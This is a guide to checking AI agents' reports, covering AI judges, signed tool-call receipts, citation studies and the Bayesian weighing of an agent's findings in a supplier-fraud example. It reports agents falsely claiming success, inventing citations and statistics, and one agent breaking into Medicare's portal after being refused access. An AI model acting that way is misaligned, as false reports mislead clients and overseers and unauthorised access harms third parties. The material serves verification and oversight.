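In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, but the data don't establish that agents make fewer false claims to customers who can check. Only one of the three areas had such a customer, and it produced just 15 false successes. Repairing a phone service also differs from changing a booking in other ways that could matter, such as how obvious a failure is. The agents failed in 11% of telecom runs and 22% of airline runs, so telecom would have had about half as many false claims as airline even if the agents had reported their failures equally honestly in both. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis. A proper test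 would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it matters how the checking helped. The agents may have been more careful because the customer could check, or the customer may have told them during the run that the problem was still there. In the second case, being able to look at the registry's site doesn't help a client unless they look.

### When a second AI helps

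A client with hundreds of reports may want another model to check them. Advani tested five AI judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs. Each judge read a transcript, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and rated its confidence.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The highest score across all judges and instructions was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checklists and step-by-step review didn't help much, and neither did giving the judge the official list of actions the task required. Flagging the tenth of all runs that Sonnet rated most suspicious would find 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% for flagging a tenth at random.

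This is partly because the judges believed confident language. When Advani removed the agent's final message, four of the five judges did better, though only slightly. A simple program that looked for telltale words and word pairs scored 0.83. The tenth of runs it rated most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. But someone has to train such a program on many runs with known outcomes, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The company with one filing therefore can't use such a program, though a business with thousands of similar conversations could.

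A newer experiment had much better results with an AI judge. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, control a robot in 30 tasks, such as standing dominoes in a row. When Claude Code claimed to have completed a task, the claim was false 26.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Codex. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra judge, in a fresh session, whether the task had been completed, using only the task's instruction and hint and the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and accepted 95.4% of its true ones. For Codex, the figures were 80.9% and 98.7%.

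In one of these runs, Codex reported that it had placed four dominoes in a chain and that one had fallen over, but it still declared the task complete. The judge, which was the same model without the history of the job, rejected the claim because the chain had a gap.

Advani's judges had to work out the end state from a long conversation, while Bai and colleagues' judge could see it. The agent's persuasive wording explains only part of the difference in results, because the best score was still only 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agent had written. Reconstructing the final state of a database from a list of requests and replies is evidently hard for these models even without that wording.

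The robot result also somewhat overstates how well AI judges perform. Bai and colleagues based it on 23 of the 30 tasks. They left out one task that neither agent managed and six whose outcome was hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, because the judge rejected many true completions of those six. That was reasonable for their purpose of finding out whether agents overlook visible failures, but the rates don't apply to tasks in general. Their judge was also much newer than Advani's. Nobody has given the same judge both a transcript and a picture of the result for the same tasks, so it is uncertain how much each difference matters. The most likely explanation is that a picture of the result makes the question easier.

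Even a good judge accepts some false claims. If the judge's rates held for all of Claude Code's claims, about 10% of the claims the judge accepted would be false, compared with 26% before the check. For Codex, the share would fall from 22% to about 5%.

Checking each step is a poor substitute for checking the result. When Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object properly, 81.2% of failed runs still ended in a claim of success, down from 87.5%. An agent can likewise fill in every field of the registry's form correctly but never submit it.

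A client who uses a second AI should therefore show it the end state and the original instruction, but not the agent's report. For the filing, an employee could take a screenshot of the registry's list of requests and ask a model in a new session whether it contains the right request. The employee can check a single filing by reading the list, but using a second AI is worthwhile when there are hundreds.

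### How signed receipts work

When an action leaves no end state, a client has to rely on a record the agent can't write. Basu proposes a signed receipt for every tool call. In his example, a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice:

1. The model requests a mailbox search, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The runtime computes a hash of the search request and another of the raw results. A hash is a short string calculated from data. If anyone changes a single character of the data, the hash changes too, and it is practically impossible to find other data with the same hash.
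3. The runtime creates a receipt that contains an identification number, the name of the tool, the two hashes, the time, the number of results (three) and facts such as the senders' names. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the results and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the matching receipt.
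5. A checking program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the contents. If the model wrote that Alice had sent five emails, the program flags the sentence, because the receipt records three.

The signature prevents the model from inventing a receipt for a search that never took place. The receipt for the email search is genuine, so only the comparison reveals that the reported number of emails is wrong.

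In the format Basu describes, the signature covers the identification number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change that number from three to five without invalidating the signature, although Basu writes that the signature would reveal such a change. Recounting the stored results would expose the change, since the signature covers their hash, but signing the number as well would be simpler.

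The signature is also an HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. An HMAC protects a client against the model but not against the firm that runs the software. A client that doubts the firm's honesty needs digital signatures with separate keys for signing and checking, and an early copy of the log that the firm can't replace.

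To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in four languages, each with a request, simulated tool results and an answer. He inserted an error into 1,200 of the answers, 200 for each of six types of error, and left the other 600 correct.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
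| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%. The two figures should match because each type had the same number of cases. The system also raised a false alarm on 4% of the correct answers. This mattered little in the test because two-thirds of the answers contained an error. If only one answer in ten contained an error, about 28% of the alarms would be false, even at the 91% detection rate.

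Basu chose the types of error and inserted them himself, and real errors may be harder to detect. A changed number is much easier to catch than a slightly misleading paraphrase. The system also relies on the model to label its claims. Between 8% and 15% of answers lacked labels, depending on the model, and the system treats everything in those answers as unsupported. A model could also label a guess as an observation, and the checking program would have to catch this by comparing the text with the receipt.

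A receipt proves what a tool returned, but not that the information is true. If the register lists an old address, so will the receipt. A receipt also doesn't prove that the agent reasoned correctly or that an action had the intended effect. If the registry's site only saved the request as a draft, the receipt for the call would still be genuine.

Receipts also require the runtime to carry out the calls itself. If the company hires an outside service whose agent uses its own tools, there may be no receipts for the individual steps. In that case, Basu suggests repeating any calculations, looking for impossible dates, and fetching the cited pages again.

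### Zero-knowledge proofs and evidence graphs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without the provider disclosing how the model works inside. A client could use such a proof to check that the provider had not substituted a cheaper model.

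A proof that a particular model produced an output would not show that the output is true. If the model invents a reference number for a filing, the proof will confirm only that the model produced that number. Basu writes that such proofs are also slow: zkAgent, a system for agents, needs minutes per request, and zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Basu is promoting a competing method, and faster systems may follow, so speed shouldn't decide the matter. The stronger objection is that the proof doesn't establish whether the agent's claim is true, which is what the client wants to know. A client who worries about both a substituted model and false claims could use proofs and receipts together.

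The records can be too long for anyone to read. A claim-to-evidence graph connects each claim to the steps and files behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its session record. Ordinary software first divides the record into messages, tool calls and results. A second AI then groups these into larger steps and adds labelled connections, for example that a step *uses* a file, a test *checked* a change, or a result *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the connections back to the original output.

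Kim and colleagues point out that the records at the bottom of the graph are mechanical copies, whereas the groups and connections are the second AI's interpretation, so the records deserve more trust. If the graph connects "no other links" to a search of 300 filings, the reviewer should open the search results and check whether they contain 300 filings. A claim with no connection may be unsupported, or the second AI may have missed the evidence. The program's log of how it built the graph can help the reviewer decide which.

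*VeriGraph* (2026) has the working agent build part of the graph as it goes. The agent can attach a statement only to a result that already exists in its workspace, and it can base a conclusion only on earlier statements, so it can't use two claims to support each other. But the agent still decides what a result means, so it could attach "the director's address" to the address of another man with the same name.

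Kim and colleagues illustrate their program with two sessions, one in data analysis and one in programming, but do not measure how many errors reviewers find with it. For now, a graph is best used as an index to the transcript. It can make a long record practical to check, but it adds no evidence that an action happened.

### Actions the report leaves out

All these checks start from the agent's claims, so they can't find actions the report omits, which can be the most serious kind. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an internal agent that OpenAI assigned in June 2026 to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

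Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents a minister released to parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, the agent also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or personal information.

The published accounts don't include what the agent wrote in its report, so we don't know whether it mentioned the break-in. But its task was to report on medical spending, and a client could have checked every figure in such a report, found them all correct, and still not known how the agent obtained them.

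OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, when it reviewed the records of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified the Australian agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. A client usually has only one run to examine, so the same kind of review should take hours at most.

For that review, the company should start with the runtime's log, including the logs of any subagents, and check whether the report mentions each logged action. Most will be missing, which is normal for a short report. The company can skip routine searches and concentrate on calls that used a password or that sent, created, changed, deleted or paid for something. It should also look for refusals. If a site denied the agent access and the agent later obtained data from the same organisation, someone should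 read all the log entries in between.

Software can do part of this work by listing every receipt that the final report doesn't refer to. In the supplier case, the instruction allowed the agent to read only public pages. An unreported visit to a second public register would be harmless, but an unreported login to the supplier's customer portal would need an explanation even if the agent changed nothing there.

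The runtime's log may be incomplete. An agent that can write and run its own programs may take dozens of actions within a single tool call, and the log might show only that a program ran. The company should therefore check records that other systems keep, such as the sent-mail folder, the card statement, the sign-in history of any account the agent could use, and the network's list of sites the agent contacted. Comparing shared folders with a copy from before the run will reveal any files the agent changed. These checks are much easier if the agent had few permissions, because there are fewer places to look.

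These records also have to still exist when someone needs them. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in after almost two months only because it had kept its run records. The client should find out how long its provider stores the logs and save its own copy on the day the agent finishes.

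## Checking the sources behind a finding

A log can prove that the agent opened a page of the company register, but someone still has to compare the page with what the agent wrote about it. In tests from 2026, most of the links agents cited worked and led to pages on the right subject, but the pages often did not support the sentences that cited them.

A citation can fail in five ways, and each needs a different check:

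| What is wrong | In the supplier case | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | The agent invented the link to the director's register entry | Open the link |
| The page exists, but the agent never opened it | The agent relied on a line in the search results | Read the runtime's log |
| The page is on the topic but does not support the claim | The entry gives the director a different address | Read the passage |
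| The page supports the claim but is unreliable | A business directory still lists an address from 2015 | Compare it with the official register |
| Several pages repeat one origin | Three directories copied one register entry | Trace each page's source |

An agent can describe a page correctly without opening it, because search results usually include a title and a few lines of text. Xiao and Yu note that these lines can contain the information an agent needs. But an agent that reads only these lines will miss anything further down the page, such as a note that the director has moved.

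### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open every web address that ten AI systems gave in their answers to 100 research questions. They looked up the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and the link was out of date, and they counted addresses with no copy as fabricated. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% were fabricated by this test.

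The highest rate of fabricated addresses, 13.3%, came from Google's deep research agent, which searches many pages and writes a long report with citations. It cited about 113 addresses per question, so an average report contained about 15 fabricated ones. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues pool the two and find that deep research agents fabricate addresses more than twice as often as models with an ordinary search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the pooled addresses, and OpenAI's rate was below the average for models with ordinary search, so deep research itself may not be the cause. Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested.

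An address missing from the archive may still be real, because the archive doesn't visit every page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but these missing pages push the rates up. The archive can miss pages in company registers, for example, because a register may create a page only when someone searches for a company. If the link to the director's entry is dead, the company should look him up in the register itself before concluding that the agent invented the source.

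Software can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests addresses and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's shares of probably fabricated addresses for the first two models (1.8% and 0.5%) are higher than their final dead-link totals, but the improvement is large either way. A weaker model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

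The program tests only whether a page loads. A model could pass by replacing an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

A large firm's report can have the same fault. GPTZero examined the 45 citations in a report on agentic AI by the consulting firm KPMG and found that only 5 pointed accurately to real sources. KPMG withdrew the report. GPTZero sells detection software and gains from publicity about such errors, so a reader has reason to check its count. Anyone with the list of references can easily do this by looking up each one, which would take an hour and a half at two minutes per reference.

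The other 40 citations could have failed for different reasons. Some of the works may not exist, like the invented court decisions that some lawyers have cited. Others may exist, but the citation gives the wrong title, author or address, a mistake people also make without software. The total doesn't show how many citations failed for each reason, or how much of the report an AI wrote.

The five accurate citations need checking too, since a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. A reader who has only the finished report can look up the source and check whether it supports the sentence, but can't find out whether the writer opened it. A client with access to the agent's log can check both.

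### Working links, unsupported claims

At the accounting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program matched each sentence in the resulting reports with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. An AI judge then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it. These are six of the 14 models:

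| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A client who clicks a few links and sees pages about the right company has learned little about whether the claims are true. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

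Support also fell as agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues ran two of the models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls. With at most 2 calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 10, the figures were 45.9% and 74.4%, and with up to 150, they were 16.7% and 57.9%. The average fall was 42 percentage points, more than half of the starting level, though the paper's abstract gives it as "approximately 42%". The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

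Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information and mixed up facts from different pages. But their scoring method may explain part of the fall. The judge compared a sentence with each of its cited pages separately, and failed the pair if the page didn't support every fact in the sentence. Suppose an agent writes "The manager and the director share a registered address" and links to each man's register entry. The two entries together prove the sentence, but it could fail twice because neither entry supports all of it. An agent that has read more pages probably writes more sentences that combine facts from different pages.

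Two searches aren't enough to rule out other links between two men, so the company shouldn't respond by limiting its agent to two tool calls. It could instead split the work into small searches with a separate report on each, though the experiment didn't test whether that helps.

### Which agent introduced the error

Many research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems with a similar division of labour. A searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher writes notes from the results, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. One of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, also has a planner that writes the outline.

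The researchers first searched the final reports of three systems for sentences that needed a citation but lacked adequate support from the sources they cited. Of the sentences that needed support, 58.7% had it in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. The researchers then traced each faulty sentence backwards, comparing each agent's text only with what that agent had received, and stopped at the first agent that had added an error.

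Of AI-Q's errors, 84.7% were traced to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support. In the rest, it dropped citations, gave too few, or relied on notes that had none. The researcher made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, but much of what it wrote never reached the final report. The tracing method also understates the researcher's share, because if the orchestrator drops the citation from a note that was already false, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

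In MS-Agent, some final reports cited the system's own internal notes as sources. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator repeatedly invented exact statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that TrajectoryKit's smaller model caused this, but they did not test it by running the same system with different models.

The agents were most reliable when they dealt with one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were wrong in 3.8% of cases, but its summaries of all the pages from a search were wrong in 62.0%. The researchers therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher agent's notes, and the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well (69.6%). These averages have standard errors of three to four points, so chance may account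 for some of the gain. But a client can easily add such an instruction, and the company's instruction already requires the exact wording of each source.

### Agents that stop searching too early

An agent may quote every source correctly and still not have checked everything its conclusion depends on. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* using 215 questions, each asking for an answer that met at least three conditions. During each search, a second model tracked whether the results had confirmed each condition, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent had affirmed it, denied it or not addressed it. The researchers counted an answer as underverified if any condition was still open or refuted when the agent answered.

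The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified, meaning it had not confirmed every condition. These included 19.1% of its answers that were correct. The ledger showed four patterns among the agents: asserting a condition without evidence, overlooking a refutation they had already found, repeating searches that produced nothing new, and stopping without looking at one of the conditions.

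Making an agent search longer helped less than showing it what it still had to check. One agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, originally got 39.1% right. Forcing it to continue added about 27 steps per question and raised this to 41.3%. Showing it the current state of each condition after every step raised its score to 50.7%, and it needed fewer steps than before. Tongyi DeepResearch gained only about two points. In the supplier case, a shared address must meet three conditions: both entries belong to the right men, the addresses match down to the flat number, and the dates overlap. The company can list these in its instruction, although Ko and colleagues tested an automatic tracker, not a written list.

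All of these agents ran on open models, but commercial ones stop searching early too. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a simulated online shop that steers agents towards worse products. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best available. In a case from *SciExplore* (2026), an agent was looking for mutations in a particular gene that had been linked to a brain condition. It found no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no such evidence existed. An agent that reports "Found no other links" could likewise have checked only the first page.

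Earlier training may contribute to the problem. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that in a test called SeekBench, search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and did much worse once a question went beyond their knowledge. A model probably knows nothing about one company's purchasing manager, so good results on public tests may overstate how well it will investigate him.

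### Why the tests give different scores

Claude Opus 4.6 took part in three tests of research reports from 2026, with very different results:

| Test | What the score measures | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Share of citations in which the page supports the claim | 54.2% |
| DRACO | Weighted share of experts' criteria that the report meets | 59.8% |
| DREAM | How well the report ties its claims to sources | 4.78 |

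Onweller and colleagues scored only sentences that had a citation, so a report can do well by citing little. *DREAM* (2026) attributes the very low score in its test to reports that rarely linked a claim to a particular source. It also ran the model in an open-source program called Smolagents, while the other two tests ran the same model in other software.

Perplexity, which sells a research agent, created *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 tasks based on its users' requests. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy and only 12% on citations. An AI judge decides which criteria a report meets. The report's score is the total weight of those criteria, minus penalties for faults, divided by the highest possible total.

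Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. Google's deep research agent scored 59.0% and OpenAI's, running on o3, scored 52.1%. Perplexity designed the test, so its win deserves some suspicion. But the experts had to revise a task or its criteria if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, which worked against Perplexity.

The two Claude models rank differently depending on the measure. Opus 4.5 scored much higher than Opus 4.6 in Onweller and colleagues' test of support (76.8% against 54.2%) but much lower in DRACO (46.7% against 59.8%). A report that makes a few careful claims does well on the test of support, while DRACO gives credit for covering everything the experts wanted. The test of support is closer to what the company needs when a finding may lead to someone losing his job.

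*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems on 40 tasks. For evidence, ChatGPT's deep research agent on GPT-6 scored 86.09, Meituan's LongCat 83.60, Claude Opus 5 69.58 and Google's agent on Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.11. These scores depend partly on how each report compared with the others, so an 86 doesn't mean that the sources supported 86% of the claims. Meituan also took part in the study, which scored its own agent. Most importantly, the AI judge agreed with people about which of two reports had the better evidence, or whether they were tied, in only 58.75% of 80 comparisons. A client should not choose between two agents because of a difference of a few points.

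The judge and the choice of questions also affect the scores. Steel.dev, which publishes a ranking based on DRACO, estimates that changing the judge shifts scores by 10 to 25 points. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q twice with the same method, and it scored 58.7% on 20 questions and 64.5% on 50. None of these figures is the probability that a particular citation is correct, so someone has to check the citations that matter.

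### Checking a citation step by step

The company should check each source behind a serious finding in this order:

1. Open the page. A program can test hundreds of links in minutes, but in Rao and colleagues' experiment it could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that blocked only automated visitors. A person should therefore try any link that the program can't settle.

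2. Find the passage. If the agent has copied the exact wording, an ordinary text search is enough. If a model does the checking, it should get the passage itself with some text around it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), giving two open models the decisive passage raised their accuracy by 26 and 57 percentage points over searching alone. That was 18 and 35 points better than placing the right page among their search results.

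3. Compare the date, the quantity and any qualification. Software can flag numbers and dates that differ, but it is less reliable at judging meaning. On 50 sentences, Hirsch and colleagues' AI judge gave the same verdict as human reviewers 76% of the time. A person should make this comparison for any finding the company intends to act on, and should read past the summary. The abstract of Rao and colleagues' paper, for example, gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts for those systems add up to 23,269.

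4. Trace the claim to its origin. Follow each page's own source until you reach a document that cites nobody else, such as a filing or an eyewitness account. Pages that share an unusual phrase or the same spelling mistake probably copied it from one place. Software is good at finding matching text, but it can't always tell which page came first, because websites change the dates they display. Ten copies of one filing are still one source, and treating them as ten would make the conclusion look far more probable than it is.

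5. Confirm that the person or company is the right one. A name is not enough. Use a registration number, a full date of birth or some other detail that few people share, and get it from the company's own records. A program can compare such details exactly when both records contain them. When one record lacks them, a person has to decide, and may have to leave the question open.

6. Save a copy. Pages change and disappear: about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed. Software can do this step completely. It should store the whole page with its address, the date and time, and a hash that would reveal later changes.

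7. Search for contrary evidence. An agent can run many such searches, but someone should choose them. *DRNOISE* (2026) points out that a record which refutes a false claim helps only if the agent finds and uses it before it stops. Xiao and Yu also found that agents' answers depended more on which evidence they saw first when they had to search for the rest than when they received it all at once. The person who weighs the results should therefore have the evidence for and against a finding side by side.

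### The shared address

The agent cites two entries in the company register. An employee looks up both by registration number because the agent's links may have expired. The manager's and director's entries list the same street and house number, but only the manager's includes "Flat 2". The finding had left out this qualification, so it now reads "the same building, possibly the same flat".

The employee then compares the dates. Suppose the manager gave this address in 2016, as a director of a company that has since closed, and the supplier's director first gave it in 2023. The register may still show the old entry because nobody had a reason to update it. If the manager moved out in 2019, the two men never shared the address, even though both citations are accurate.

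The agent may also list three business directories that show the same address. If these took their data from the register, they add no further evidence. The register itself often repeats what a company wrote on a form, so the employee should get both companies' forms and see who signed them. If the same accountant submitted both, the address may be the accountant's office, which would link the two men only through a shared accountant.

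To confirm that the manager in the register is the company's manager, the employee compares the date of birth there with the one in the manager's personnel file. The supplier's registration number leads to the right entry for its director, but the address may come from another company whose director has the same name. In that case, the employee also needs to check that the two director entries give the same date of birth.

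The employee saves both entries and forms, then looks for facts that would weaken the finding by checking how many other companies use the address and whether a more recent record gives either man a different one. The agent can run both of these short searches, and the employee can repeat them.

### The shared username

The agent reports that the manager and the director use the same username on two websites. A capital I and a small L can look identical on the screen, so the employee opens both profiles and copies the usernames into a text file so that a program can compare the characters with certainty. If the profiles are visible only to members, the employee should ask the company's lawyer before creating an account to see them.

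This finding may come from a search tool that tests one username on hundreds of websites. Such a tool can report an account that doesn't exist, for instance when a site displays an ordinary page even for unused names. Its results are therefore only leads to the profiles, which are the actual source. Several websites that collect public profiles may also have copied the same profile, so the employee should count only the original accounts.

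Identifying the account owners is the hardest step. The agent needs evidence other than the username to link each account to its supposed owner. One profile might show the manager's face and name his employer, while the other has no photograph and mentions only the town where the director lives. The first account is then probably the manager's, but the second could belong to anyone in that town, including the manager himself. If the agent relies on the shared username to identify the director as the second owner, it can't then present that username as evidence of a link between the two men.

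Some websites let a new user take a name that an earlier user has given up, so an old post may come from someone else. The employee should save each profile with the date the account opened, if the site shows it. The agent can also look for contrary evidence by searching for the same username on other websites and listing every owner it can identify. If it finds a dozen unrelated people, the two accounts may match by coincidence. Even if it finds nobody else, the company still has to establish who owns the second account.

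## Weighing circumstantial evidence from automated tools

Suppose three of the agent's findings hold up when their sources are checked. The manager and the supplier's director share an address, they use the same username, and a photograph shows them together. These findings are circumstantial evidence of a hidden interest because they support that conclusion only through an inference, whereas a share certificate in the manager's name would be direct evidence. The company has to judge how strongly the three findings together support the conclusion.

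Intuition is a poor guide to weighing circumstantial evidence, even for professionals, although the arithmetic is short. Aitken and Taroni, in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, write that lawyers, judges and even forensic scientists do not always handle probability competently. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, add that fallacies are common even when people agree on the probabilities.

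### How evidence changes the odds

Suppose 10,000 companies are in the same position, and 100 of their purchasing managers (1%) have a hidden interest in the supplier. A shared address turns up for 50 of those 100, because relatives and business partners often register at the same place. It also turns up for 495 of the 9,900 managers with no interest (5%), perhaps because the manager and the supplier use the same accountant's office. So 545 companies find a shared address, and in 50 of them the manager has an interest. Finding a shared address therefore raises the probability of a hidden interest from 1% to about 9%.

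Odds make this easier to calculate. The odds of a conclusion are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds that the manager had an interest were 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, before the company found the address, and 50 to 495, or about 1 to 10, afterwards. They grew tenfold because a shared address is ten times as common among managers with an interest (50%) as among those without (5%). This factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false.

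The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. For a conclusion H and evidence E, the theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) ÷ P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

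A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 does neither, however suspicious it looks. The manager and the director are probably about as likely to both follow the local football club without a hidden interest as with one, so the ratio for that evidence is near 1.

When several pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. If the address, the username and the photograph each have a ratio of 10, the joint ratio is 1,000. Odds that start at 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. This calculation assumes that the agent found the right man and that the three findings are connected only by the interest they might reveal.

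### How tool error limits a match

A reported match can also result from a mistake by the person or tool that made the comparison. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) worked out how much the chance of such a mistake affects the value of a DNA match. Their formula applies to any tool that reports whether two things match.

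Suppose a suspect did not leave the blood at a crime scene. The laboratory could still report a match in two ways. He may happen to have the same DNA profile as the person who did, which has probability r. Or his profile is different, which has probability 1 − r, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake. The probability of that mistake is f, the false-positive rate. If the suspect did leave the blood, Thompson and colleagues assume that the laboratory is certain to report the match. The likelihood ratio is then

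LR = 1 ÷ (r + f(1 − r))

With r at one in a million and no laboratory errors, the ratio is a million. With a false-positive rate f of 1%, it is about 100. Improving the test until r is one in a billion barely changes this, because the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ f.

The table gives the probability that the suspect is the source when the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, as they might be if the police found him by searching a large database. The figures are Thompson and colleagues' odds, converted to probabilities.

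| Chance of a coincidental match | No false positives | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 48% | 33% | 8% |

People who hear that a test has a false-positive rate of 1% tend to conclude that a reported match is 99% likely to be real. Thompson and colleagues call this the false positive fallacy. The 1% is the chance of a reported match when there is no true one, whereas the client wants the chance that there is no true match when the tool has reported one. If only one suspect in about a thousand truly matches, the tool will report roughly ten false matches for every true one, and a given match has a 9% chance of being real. (The paper prints 0.0999 for this figure, but its own formula gives 0.0909.)

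Thompson and colleagues describe how such an error sent Timothy Durham to prison. A jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted him of rape in 1993, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's type. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. If two tests are independent and each errs once in 100, both will err only once in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when a laboratory repeats a test and misreads it the same way again.

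Nobody publishes f for an agent that looks for links between people. Blind tests are the best way to measure it. They are cheap for software, although they were expensive for laboratories, at an estimated $450,000 to $3 million a year for two tests at each of 150 American DNA laboratories. The company could give its agent pairs of people it knows are unconnected, such as volunteers from two distant offices, and count the links the agent reports.

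A small test can't support a high ratio. If the agent reports no false links in a test of 50 pairs, its true rate of false links could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% standard, so the company could defend a ratio of at most about 17 for a reported link. To defend a ratio of 100, it would need about 300 pairs without an error, and those pairs would have to be as hard as the real case, with common surnames and people who live in the same town.

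### One mistake behind three findings

A single case of mistaken identity could undermine all three of the agent's findings. Suppose the director's business partner has the same name as the manager. If the agent investigated the partner instead, it would find a shared address, a shared username and a photograph, all accurate but about the wrong person.

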